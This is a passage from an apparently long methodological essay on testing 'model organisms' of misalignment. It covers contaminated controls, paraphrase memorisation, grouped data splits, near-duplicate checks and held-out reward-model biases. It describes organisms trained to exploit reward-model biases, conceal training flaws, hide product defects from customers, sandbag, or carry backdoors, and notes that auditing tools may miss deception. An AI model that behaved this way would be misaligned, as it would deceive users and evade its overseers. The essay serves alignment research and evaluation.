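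In an early test, the control gave misaligned answers more often than the organism did (4.65 per cent of the time, compared with 3.28 per cent). System prompts about medicine, which should have brought out the misbehaviour, reduced it.

The cause was Qwen's chat template. When the user supplies no system prompt, the template inserts one that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. It had inserted this prompt in all 10,000 training examples and in the test that the researcher regarded as the clean baseline. The baseline therefore resembled the training data more closely than tests with any other system prompt did.

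The researcher then studied the control itself, asking it 26 questions with and without the sentence about Qwen's identity. The runs differed only in the seed and the number of answers per question.

| Model | With the identity sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched Qwen | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Control, seed 0 | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Control, seed 1 | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Control, seed 2 | 5.36% | 1.68% |

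The pattern held for all three seeds, so an unlucky run doesn't explain it. Part of the difference for seed 0 comes from the scoring, which excludes incoherent answers. With the identity sentence, 83 per cent of the control's answers were coherent, compared with 97 per cent without it. Counting every answer narrows the difference from 2.9 to 1.7 points. The condition without the sentence is also an imperfect comparison, because it still described the model as a helpful assistant, in the same words as every training example.

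It is unclear why training on helpful conversations did any harm. Many of the conversations had several turns, and GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the last answer. The earlier answers came from an older collection, and an audit rated about 6 per cent of that collection's preferred answers as not harmless. The control may have learnt from harmful answers among these. Alternatively, the fine-tuning may have weakened some of Qwen's earlier safety training. Training another copy on conversations known to be harmless would help decide between these explanations, but the researcher did not run that test.

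### Checking the control

Anyone who read a single training example as Qwen received it would have found the sentence. A dataset file doesn't show the example in this form, because the template adds its text later. Researchers should therefore decode some of the final token sequences into text, for both the organism and the control, and mark the tokens that count toward the loss. The marks would also show whether a model is trained to imitate the earlier answers in a conversation or only receives them as context. Researchers should inspect the test prompts in the same way.

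Any wording that appears in every training example could become a trigger, so researchers can remove or vary it. Kane and colleagues repeated aligned examples for their organisms with an empty system prompt and with several general ones, so that good behaviour would not depend on one particular system prompt.

Varying the system prompt at test time then shows whether training has made the model sensitive to it. Let $r_C$ and $r_S$ again be the rates of misbehaviour for the control and the starting model. The sensitivity that training created is

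$$D = \left(r_C^{\text{with}} - r_C^{\text{without}}\right) - \left(r_S^{\text{with}} - r_S^{\text{without}}\right).$$

For the Qwen control with seed 0, this gives $(4.99 - 2.08) - (0 - 0) = 2.91$ points. The second bracket is necessary because some system prompts change any model's behaviour. If the untouched model had also misbehaved more with the sentence, the sentence would have been a poor test prompt, not a trigger created by training. Researchers should run the organism through the same conditions, including at least one with no system prompt. Leaving the field blank doesn't guarantee that, as Qwen's template shows.

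The choice of questions matters as much as the system prompt. On the eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues, the identity sentence changed the Qwen control's rate by only 0.04 points. Almost all of the effect came from 18 questions the researcher added, which asked for practical advice, such as whether to borrow on a credit card to buy a falling stock.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case of misalignment that the standard questions can miss. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, then tested it on the standard questions with and without a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned without the system prompt, but 25.0 per cent were misaligned with it. A control contaminated this badly would pass a test that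 used only the plain questions, so the test should include some prompts that resemble the control's own training data.

Screening the data before training is more direct. The judge that scores the organism's answers can apply the same standard to every answer in the control's data, including those in earlier turns of a conversation. Its input must also include the prompts, because insecure code that would betray one user can be what another asked for.

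People should also read a random sample, since the judge may miss the fault it is meant to find. If a share $q$ of the examples is faulty, the probability that a sample of $n$ contains none of them is about $(1-q)^n$. When 6 per cent are faulty, a sample of 50 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. When 1 per cent are faulty, the same chance requires about 300 examples. Reading that many may be worth the effort, because Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment under the Python prompt when only 5 per cent of the training data was insecure code.

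A control that fails one of these checks has to be retrained on corrected data. Subtracting its misalignment rate from the organism's won't fix the comparison. In the early Qwen test, that subtraction would have given a misalignment effect of −1.37 points, as though training on bad medical advice had made the model safer.

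## How can memorised paraphrases pass for generalisation?

To produce thousands of training prompts, researchers usually start with a limited number of seed scenarios and have a language model write many reworded prompts from each. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, generated 164,470 documents from 11 key facts. If researchers then set aside a random sample of the finished prompts as a test, they test the organism on new wordings of situations already in its training data.

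A model organism can pass a held-out test by paraphrase memorisation. If its training data contained reworded versions of a test prompt, the model can recognise the situation and repeat the answer that went with it. It would get the same score if it had learnt the objective.

### A random split of reworded prompts

In a larger version of the invented shop example, the group generates 250 rewordings of each of its 40 scenarios. It holds out a random 500 of the 10,000 prompts for testing and trains on the rest. On average, each scenario has 12 or 13 prompts in the test set and about 237 in the training set.

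Suppose the organism has learnt only to match scenarios to answers. It recognises the scenario behind a new wording with probability $c = 0.98$ and then hides the fact. Otherwise it behaves like the starting model, which hides facts at a rate of $b = 0.01$. Its score on the random split is

$$c + (1-c)\,b = 0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.01 \approx 0.98.$$

A grouped split keeps everything derived from one scenario together, in either the training set or the test set. The research group could withhold two whole scenarios, which also gives 500 test prompts, though two scenarios are far too few to estimate a rate reliably. The organism has no training prompts from those scenarios to match the test prompts with, so it scores about 1 per cent.

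| What the organism learnt | 500 prompts held out at random | 500 fresh rewordings of the 40 scenarios | 500 prompts from two withheld scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match scenarios to answers | 98% | 98% | 1% |
| To pursue the objective | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Only the last column separates the two organisms. In the other two columns, the worse organism scores higher. Rewordings written after training test the same thing as rewordings held back from training, even though writing new ones sounds more rigorous.

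Using fewer rewordings of each scenario does little to keep paraphrases of test prompts out of the training set. If each scenario has $m$ wordings and researchers hold out a share $h$ of all prompts at random, the chance that a test prompt has no paraphrase in training is about $h^{m-1}$. With 5 per cent of prompts held out, that chance is 5 per cent for two wordings and 0.25 per cent for three.

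A random split also hides overfitting. Researchers normally watch the loss on held-out data and stop training when it starts to rise. Here the held-out prompts are so similar to the training prompts that the held-out loss can keep falling with the training loss while the organism gets no better at new situations.

The leak can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe trained on data made up of pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split by row often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe's accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, compared with 0.56 when the researchers kept each pair together.

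Training data for organisms with a trigger often pairs similar prompts that need different answers. In Kane and colleagues' data, for example, the same user message appears both with and without human oversight. If a test prompt's counterpart is in the training data, an organism that only matches scenarios may give the answer it learned for the counterpart. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the trigger hadn't worked.

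### Training on reworded test questions

Most direct evidence on paraphrase memorisation comes from research on benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword the questions of three benchmarks. They then fine-tuned models on the reworded questions and tested those models on the original questions.

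| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

The MMLU models trained for 16 epochs, and even Chinese translations of the questions and options raised the 13B model's score on the English test to 80.9 per cent. These are old models, and their ability to memorise a test is no longer surprising. But the same problem arises when a study trains a model organism on rewordings of 40 scenarios and tests it on more rewordings, because a high score may reflect memorisation rather than generalisation.

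Training on reworded test questions can also raise scores on questions that have no reworded copy in training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on semantic duplicates, which are test questions reworded with the same content. Scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were only similar to the test questions produced no such gain. A grouped split might therefore still overstate how well an organism generalises if the withheld scenarios come from the same generator in the same format.

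*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a project that pretrained models to study memorisation, seems to contradict the 2023 result. The project trained "standard" models on web text and "perturbed" models on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted, each up to 256 times. It also trained two "paraphrase" models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on data in which different rewordings replaced the repeated copies of the MMLU questions and of some biographies. Both scored no better than chance on the original MMLU questions.

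At least two things could explain the difference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the rewordings alone, whereas all the text that Wei and colleagues inserted made up only 0.08 per cent of the training tokens. The *Hubble* models may also have been too weak to use what they were trained on. The standard 8-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training scored 28.0 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A version trained on five times as much text scored 53.9 per cent, but it had no paraphrase counterpart.

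Researchers usually build model organisms by fine-tuning a capable model on a concentrated dataset, so the 2023 experiment is the closer comparison. Still, the *Hubble* result shows that a model trained on rewordings of a question won't always learn the answer. A random split can mislead, but how much depends on the training.

Wei and colleagues also came close to making the organism researchers' mistake. One of their inserted tests was ELLie, which asks about sentences with words left out. They randomly assigned its examples to be inserted many times, once or never, and the never-inserted examples served as a held-out set. The standard models scored almost zero on the test, but the perturbed models answered more than half of the never-inserted examples correctly.

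Many ELLie examples share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Some examples with the same first sentence had gone into the training text and others into the held-out group, and the duplicate check hadn't caught them. The researchers concluded that they couldn't use ELLie to study how repetition affects memorisation.

Another of their tests went wrong in the opposite direction. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, and the perturbed models were given only one sentence from a pair. They then did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from entirely new pairs, as the probe did on its split pairs.

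### What a paraphrase test measures

Researchers often reword test questions to catch memorisation, and this can work very well. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems that requires written solutions. With enough copies, the models reached the highest possible performance on the original problems. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers the same, the largest model (344 million parameters) solved at most two of them (0.04 per cent) at every level of contamination, and the uncontaminated model did equally badly.

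The paraphrase test worked because each problem had appeared in training in only one wording. But an organism trained on 250 wordings of each scenario has already learned to handle changes in wording, so it may pass because it has memorised the scenario rather than a particular sentence.

Schaeffer and colleagues also exposed the copying by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of the uncontaminated models. A model reciting a long memorised solution can't complete it correctly after departing from the text. This test is probably less useful for model organisms, since a model that has learnt from many wordings doesn't need to reproduce any particular text.

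A lower score on reworded questions is ambiguous too. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 300 questions from each of two school science question sets. A different model reworded the questions and left the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points for both models on both sets. But the study did not check whether the questions had been in the models' training data, and some rewordings added or omitted information. The fall could therefore come from memorisation, general sensitivity to wording, or bad rewordings.

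*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also reports large falls in scores after rewording, but finds that the ranking of models stays fairly stable. If only a few models had memorised the tests, rewording should have changed the ranking. The stable ranking fits better with the models all being sensitive to wording, although it would also fit if they had all memorised the tests to a similar degree.

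An organism may show its target behaviour less often on reworded questions because models understand the new wording less well, or because the behaviour depends on the wording it was trained on. A clean control helps to separate these explanations. The control's answers will also change in the first case, but only the organism's target behaviour will weaken in the second.

If a model behaves the same way after a prompt is reworded, that shows only that the behaviour doesn't depend on the original wording. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse long-term memories about their users, tested this with 50 reworded samples. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one kind of misuse went from 36 to 34 per cent, a difference of one sample, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68 to 76 per cent. These results are reasonable evidence that particular words didn't cause the failures. But if researchers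 had trained a model on those 50 situations, similar results wouldn't be evidence that it had learnt a goal.

A paraphrase test is more informative when researchers report the results for each scenario. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three scores for a question with several wordings: whether the model is right on all of them, how often it is right on average, and whether it is right on at least one. An organism that hides facts in half of all test prompts has the same average whether it does so in every wording of 20 scenarios and no wording of another 20, or in about half the wordings of all 40. In the first case the behaviour depends on the scenario, and in the second it is merely unreliable.

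A paraphrase test can show that an organism's behaviour doesn't depend on the exact wording of its training prompts. This is useful to know because an auditor won't use the same wording as the training data. To claim that the organism has learnt an objective, researchers need to test it in situations that were absent from training in any wording.

### When rewording helps a model learn

Varied wording helps models learn facts in a form they can use, so it might seem unfair to treat reworded training data as a source of error. The *Hubble* biographies support this. Each describes an invented person, such as a diver named Dora Sloan who was born in Phoenix. The researchers removed one detail and had the model choose it from several candidates. Given the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on repeated copies chose correctly 100 per cent of the time, and the model trained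 on paraphrases 89 per cent.

When the prompt gave only the person's name, the order reversed, and the paraphrase model chose the right detail more often for biographies with many repetitions. Wei and colleagues conclude that training on rewordings gives a model a stronger memory for meaning than training on exact copies. However, the 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model could not produce the details when it had to write them itself.

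This is a good reason to keep the rewordings in the training data, and it is why synthetic document fine-tuning uses so many types of document, but it doesn't justify a random split. Dora Sloan's birthplace is a single fact, so a question in new words fairly tests whether the model knows it. But an objective such as raising sales at the customer's expense has to apply to products and tricks that the training data never mentions.

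Some tests fall between these two. In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws a conclusion from facts that are in its training data but not in its prompt. Wei and colleagues added conversations between people with assigned personas, such as a dancer who dislikes country music, to the training data, but not the persona descriptions. When given a username, the models picked the right persona out of ten about as often as by guessing. The best model did better in the other direction, picking the right username for a persona 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing.

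The models had therefore learnt a little that no training text stated. An organism that acts on unstated consequences of its documents gives better evidence of a usable belief than one that only restates their claims in new words. The weak *Hubble* results also suggest that a model can memorise a text without learning to act on what it implies.

### Memorised text in model organisms

Model organisms do reproduce their training data, sometimes without any relevant prompt. A method called perplexity differencing makes this easy to see. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It equals $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and one that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. The method works as follows:

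1. Take about 10,000 fragments of three tokens each from general text, such as web pages or Python code.
2. Have the organism continue each fragment for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The fragment can stand alone or form the opening of the assistant's reply to "Tell me anything".
3. Compute the perplexity of each continuation under the organism and under a reference model, usually the starting model.
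4. Sort the continuations by the reference model's perplexity minus the organism's.
5. Read the top of the list.

If the organism gives each token of a sentence a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.1, their perplexities differ by 8.75. For an ordinary sentence, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45, they differ by only about 0.2. Ranking sentences by this difference therefore puts the ones that fine-tuning has made much more probable at the top.

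The developers tried this on 76 organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, including models with backdoors, false beliefs and emergent misalignment. For the vast majority, the top of the list revealed what the model had been trained to do. When a backdoor consisted of one fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even though the prompt did not contain the trigger. A reference model from an unrelated family worked nearly as well as the starting model.

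The method also helped an auditing agent more than any other tool tested on *AuditBench*, raising its average success rate to 0.73. This result also suggests a weakness in the organisms. A model that became deceptive on its own would probably not reveal its aim when asked to continue three random tokens, so an auditor's success on these organisms may not carry over to such a model.

Some of the revealing continuations were training sentences, but others showed behaviour that the training data did not contain, so these results do not prove that the organisms had only memorised. In models with emergent misalignment, for example, harmful statements on subjects outside the training data also ranked near the top. Measuring memorisation requires comparing the continuations with the training set, and a clean control would show how much text any model repeats after similar training.

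Finding nothing does not prove generalisation either. The method missed the sandbagging in a group of models that deliberately underperform on tests. In one case it found an unrelated habit of using double negatives, which the builders had added as a distraction.

*AuditBench*'s document-trained Qwen organisms sometimes bring up training material in ordinary use. In a separate check of 18,584 completions generated without the system prompt that names the model as PRISM-4, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, the fictional names from the training documents.

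The training was meant to produce some of those mentions. A mention of PRISM-4 in an answer about AI systems, for example, could be ordinary use of a learnt fact. But the researchers judged 41 per cent of a sample of 300 mentions to be unrelated to the prompt. If the sample was representative, about 6 per cent of all completions brought up the fictional material when it had no connection with the prompt. About half of these also described the model's hidden behaviour as though it were a documented fact.

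Uniform training data seems to be one cause of the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model organism. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that, in four families of organisms, fine-tuning adds a constant bias to the internal activations, which is readable even on unrelated text. Removing the bias made the organisms do worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, as one would expect if the bias came from overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the bias, but sometimes made the organism learn its objective less well. Wang and colleagues report that narrow training can also degrade chat quality and natural reasoning.

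### Finding near-duplicates

Researchers can search the training data for prompts that resemble the test prompts before they trust a test set. The simplest check looks for shared runs of words, or n-grams. An embedding check turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and flags pairs whose lists are close. Researchers can also ask a language model whether two prompts are the same question.

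Yang and colleagues compared these checks on 200 pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects. Half the pairs were rewordings and half were random. The table gives each check's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are rewordings with the share of rewordings that the check flags. A perfect check scores 1, and random flagging scores 0.5.

| Method | Algebra, reworded | Sociology, reworded | US history, reworded | Translated into Chinese, three subjects |
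|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0 to 0.179 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 to 1 |
| Embedding search, then a model judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.950 to 0.990 |

The zeros for word overlap make the check look worse than it would on ordinary rewordings, because Yang and colleagues' procedure rejects any rewording that a check such as word overlap can still detect, and tries again. The zeros do show how easy it is to write rewordings that evade the check. Word overlap may still miss many rewordings in organism data, because researchers usually ask the generator for as much variety as possible.

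Word-overlap checks miss more than obvious rewordings. Fragments that recur across imperfect copies of a text add up in a model's memory. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested how well an outsider could tell that a model had been trained on versions of a given text, using a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and ten copies with 4 tokens replaced gave 0.87. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy.

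Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated a related experiment while pretraining a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model completed 74.4 per cent of the test sequences word for word, although a search for exact matches would have found none of them in its training data.

The same check also produces false positives. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) suggests that questions with repeated answer patterns, such as "True, False", can look leaked when they are not. In organism data, a system prompt shared by every example would also make examples look leaked, so researchers should remove it before comparing prompts.

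Embedding checks depend on a similarity threshold, and no single threshold suits every subject. In Yang and colleagues' data, a threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions. The problem is worse for model organisms because their prompts are often all about one subject. Two shop conversations about different defects may have more similar embeddings than a polite email and an angry message describing the same scenario.

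A model judge avoids the threshold but can only compare the pairs it is given. In the invented example, comparing all 500 test prompts with all 9,500 training prompts would take 4.75 million judgements. To avoid comparing every pair, Yang and colleagues use embeddings to find the few closest training items for each test item. The judge can't catch a duplicate that this search misses.

The judge also needs a definition of "the same". Yang and colleagues found training and test problems in GSM8K about the sum of two people's ages that differed only in the names and numbers. They left open whether this counts as contamination. The equivalent for a model organism is a test item that repeats a trick from training with a different product. Whether that counts as contamination depends on whether the researchers claim that the organism learnt the trick or something more general.

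If researchers don't have the training data, they can test for memorisation by giving a model part of a test and checking whether it continues with the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model that answered a programming problem and then wrote out the next four problems from the same test, including a typo in one of them. This shows that some starting models have been trained on public test sets before anyone fine-tunes an organism. But a model trained on rewordings wouldn't recite the original, so the absence of recitation is little evidence that the model wasn't trained on paraphrases of the test.

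Some audits combine several checks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) looks first for identical text, then for shared runs of 13 tokens and finally for similar meaning. This suits data from many outside sources, but researchers who generate their own data can more easily record the seed scenario of every prompt and split by that label. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) does this with its test items, keeping all variants of one trap for the model on the same side of the split.

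The labels don't help if two seed scenarios are really the same. Generators do repeat material without being prompted to. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model. But seeds are much easier to check than prompts. The invented group's 40 scenarios form only 780 pairs, and a person could read them all.

The data also has to be split by the right unit. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, recommends splitting by medical consultation, because two test pairs from the same consultation share a transcript and a list of facts. The first version of the *KinyaMed* dataset (2026) was split by the wrong unit. Its builders withheld whole families of examples, and their automatic report showed no identical text or shared families between training and test. But the label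 of each example depended on a phrase, and all 114,321 test rows used a phrase from the training data, an overlap that the report had recorded from the beginning in a field nobody read.

Organism studies that report making the same mistake in their own first test set are hard to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) at least keeps a separate subset of its test prompts filtered for contamination. The lack of reports may mean that organism researchers usually split their data well, or that they don't check, since a random split gives the organism a high score and no sign that anything is wrong. Readers can tell which only if a study publishes the seed scenario behind each training and test prompt.

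## What should be held out so that success shows the objective was learnt?

Keeping each seed scenario in either the training set or the test set stops an organism from passing a test by recognising reworded training prompts. Passing still doesn't show that the organism learnt the objective, because new scenarios can share a subject, a task or a trick with the training data. If the shop organism has only learnt to hide product defects, it will pass every test involving a new defective product, even though the group wanted it to raise sales by whatever means worked.

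### What each kind of test leaves open

The table lists six things researchers can withhold, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest. Its entries are for the case where the shop organism is trained on customers' questions about electrical goods with a hidden defect.

| Withheld from training | Test in the shop example | Shortcut that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | New phrasings of the question about the laptop's worn battery | Recognise the laptop and repeat the answer that went with it |
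| Scenario | A vacuum cleaner with a cracked hose | Hide any defect in an electrical product |
| Subject area | A travel policy with a ruinous exclusion | Hide any drawback that a customer asks about |
| Task | A summary of customer reviews for the shop's website | Leave out bad news in any text about a product |
| Response format | A ranking of products in a form that other software reads | Suppress bad facts in any format |
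| Instance of the objective | A customer who needs a basic kettle and could be talked into a dearer one | Treat customers badly in general |

The last row describes a held-out objective, an instance of the objective that does not appear in the training data in any wording. This test comes closest to showing that the model learnt a goal, because hiding defects doesn't help the model pass it. But an organism with emergent misalignment might also push the more expensive kettle, simply because it gives bad advice. The group could check for this with questions where bad advice earns the shop nothing.

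If a test differs from the training data in many ways at once, a pass is impressive, but a failure doesn't show which difference caused it. Donnelly and colleagues' organism almost never used its section sign in simulated office scenarios, which differed from its training data in subject, task and format, so any of the three could have been responsible. A series of test sets, each adding one further change, would show where the behaviour stops.

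### Assigning before generating

Researchers can build these test sets with a grouped split:

1. Write down the objective in one sentence, then list its instances and several scenarios for each.
2. Read all the scenarios and merge any that are really the same.
3. Assign whole instances to training or test at random, before generating any text. Withhold some whole scenarios from the training instances as well.
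4. Generate the two sides separately, so that the generator never sees examples from one side while writing the other.
5. Label every prompt with its instance and scenario.
6. Search for near-duplicates across the split, using embeddings and then a model judge. If a training prompt matches a test scenario, remove the whole training scenario, because its other rewordings probably match too.
7. Search the data from every other training stage for the test instances, including documents and system prompts.
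8. Choose the training settings on one set of withheld scenarios and keep the rest for the final test.

Suppose the shop group lists eight ways to raise sales at the customer's expense, such as hiding defects, inventing shortages and recommending useless extras, with five scenarios for each. It withholds all 10 scenarios for two of these ways. It also withholds two scenarios for each of the other six, one for choosing the training settings and one for the final test. The organism trains on the remaining 18.

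The group can then compare the organism's rates on fresh rewordings of the 18 training scenarios, on 6 new scenarios with familiar tricks, and on 10 scenarios with unfamiliar tricks. A sharp fall between the first two rates suggests that the organism memorised the training scenarios. A fall between the second and third suggests that it learnt six tricks without the goal behind them.

Training and test prompts from the same generator share its style, even when they are generated separately. The group can check that the organism isn't reacting to that style by writing some of the test prompts by hand or using a second generator.

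### The biases withheld from the auditing-game organism

The auditing-game organism can pursue high scores from reward models in many separate ways, one for each of the 52 biases in its documents. Marks and colleagues withheld some of these biases from the later training that taught the organism to exploit them. Sheshadri and colleagues did the same in their Llama replication, using 46 biases for training and 5 for testing. The remaining bias may be the supposed penalty for admitting to flaws in training, which they used for concealment training.

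They couldn't generate data for each bias separately, because they started from ordinary user prompts and several biases can apply to the same answer. For example, one bias can apply to any answer that contains a number, and another to any answer that mentions an animal. They therefore removed every example in which a classifier found that the organism had exploited, or could have exploited, one of the five test biases.

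For the test, Claude wrote about 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five used in training and the five withheld. It tried to choose prompts where exploiting the bias would be plainly out of place, such as a request for a Caesar salad dressing recipe to test the bias towards chocolate in recipes. The organism answered each prompt once, and a judge model checked whether the answer exploited the bias.

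Preference training made the organism exploit both the trained and the withheld biases more often than it had after the document stage. Supervised fine-tuning also raised the rate for trained biases, but it lowered the rate for withheld biases below the document-stage level, perhaps because of the leaky filter described earlier. If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only the trained biases, both methods would have seemed to instil the objective.

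The five biases were held out of the preference stage, but the organism had already seen documents that described them and stated that reward models favour them. It therefore only had to recall this and act on it, rather than work out what a reward model might like.

The result is still good evidence that the organism didn't simply memorise answers, since the filter had removed demonstrations of those five biases. Preference training apparently taught it a general rule, but at least two rules fit the result. The organism may try to get high scores from reward models, or it may do whatever the invented Oxford study lists.

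A second test separates these rules using biases absent from all the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, such as a preference for bullet points. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. An organism whose objective is high scores from reward models should follow their preferences more often than a mathematician's.

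| Biases | Described in the documents | Practised in preference training | What exploiting them shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 for training | Yes | Yes | The organism has the habits that training rewarded |
| 5 withheld | Yes | No | It acts on described biases without having practised them |
| New ones in news articles | No | No | It seeks high scores, if it follows reward models more than other sources |

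Training made little difference to the Llama organism's preference for reward models over other sources, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In an organism built from Haiku, a small Claude model, this preference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Llama, because most of the Llama evidence comes from biases that the documents described.

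Llama's weak result doesn't prove that the model lacks the objective, because it may fail to connect a remark in one article with a question about another. Researchers could check by telling the starting model to maximise the reward model's score and giving it the same articles. If the starting model also ignored the preference, the test was too hard to reveal the objective.

The Llama organism's activations provide some evidence of a shared mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that ideally each represent one concept. One feature was active when the organism quoted country populations, recommended films, urged users to vote or exploited several other biases. The same feature was active on the documents' mentions of the Oxford study.

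But they found this feature by inspecting the 20 most active ones, and in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The feature would be stronger evidence if it were active for the five withheld biases and inactive when the starting model recommended a film at a user's request.

### Tests on which rival explanations disagree

The news-article test is informative because the two explanations predict different results. A standard thought experiment has the same structure. An agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Its reward is

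$$O_{\text{door}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reaches a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

but a reward $O_{\text{red}}$ for reaching anything red would have had the same value in every training maze. A thousand new mazes with red doors would show that the agent can find its way around, without revealing which of the two goals it learnt. One maze with a blue door and a red box would be more useful. If the agent reliably goes to the blue door, it was looking for doors, and if it goes to the box, it was looking for red things. If it wanders about, it may have no stable goal outside the mazes it knows.

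In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs and recording which object it reached first.

The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on red crosses tends to pursue crosses, even though the reward didn't favour either feature. Brown and Young attribute the preference to the type of network, so it may not apply to language models. But the experiment shows that an agent can act coherently on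 a goal that the researchers didn't specify.

For the shop organism, the equivalent of the blue door is a contrast item, a prompt that closely resembles a training prompt but calls for the opposite answer. For example, a customer might ask about the second-hand laptop's battery in the same words as in training, but be choosing between that laptop and a new one at twice the price, so that honesty about the battery raises sales.

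| What the organism learnt | Worn battery, as in training | New product with a defect | Basic or dearer kettle | Worn battery, dearer laptop available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its training scenarios | Hides it | Honest | Honest | Hides it |
| To hide defects | Hides it | Hides it | Honest | Hides it |
| To mislead customers | Hides it | Hides it | Pushes the dearer one | Hides it |
| To raise sales | Hides it | Hides it | Pushes the dearer one | Reveals it |

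Only the last column distinguishes an organism that pursues sales from one that misleads customers whether or not the shop gains. An honest model would also reveal the defect in that column, so the group should score contrast items in pairs. The organism succeeds on a pair if it hides the defect in the ordinary version and reveals it in the contrast version. A starting model that hides defects 1 per cent of the time can succeed on at most about 1 per cent of pairs, and an organism that always hides them succeeds on none.

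No set of held-out tests can rule out every other explanation for a model's success. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same reports, but neither can observe whether the sun was shining. The system could learn to state what it believes or what the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are correct throughout training, both policies earn the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

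The theorem is about training, but behavioural tests face a similar difficulty when researchers can't check which answer is right. Model organisms are an easier case, because researchers choose the objective and can work out what it implies for each test item. They can therefore exclude any rival rule they think of, though a rule nobody thought of may still fit all the results. A paper should name the rival rules that its tests excluded.

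### Rates with and without a trigger

Some organisms should misbehave only when a trigger is present. For these, Wang and colleagues define the behaviour rate of a model $M$ as

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x)\in \mathcal{Y}(x)\}\big],$$

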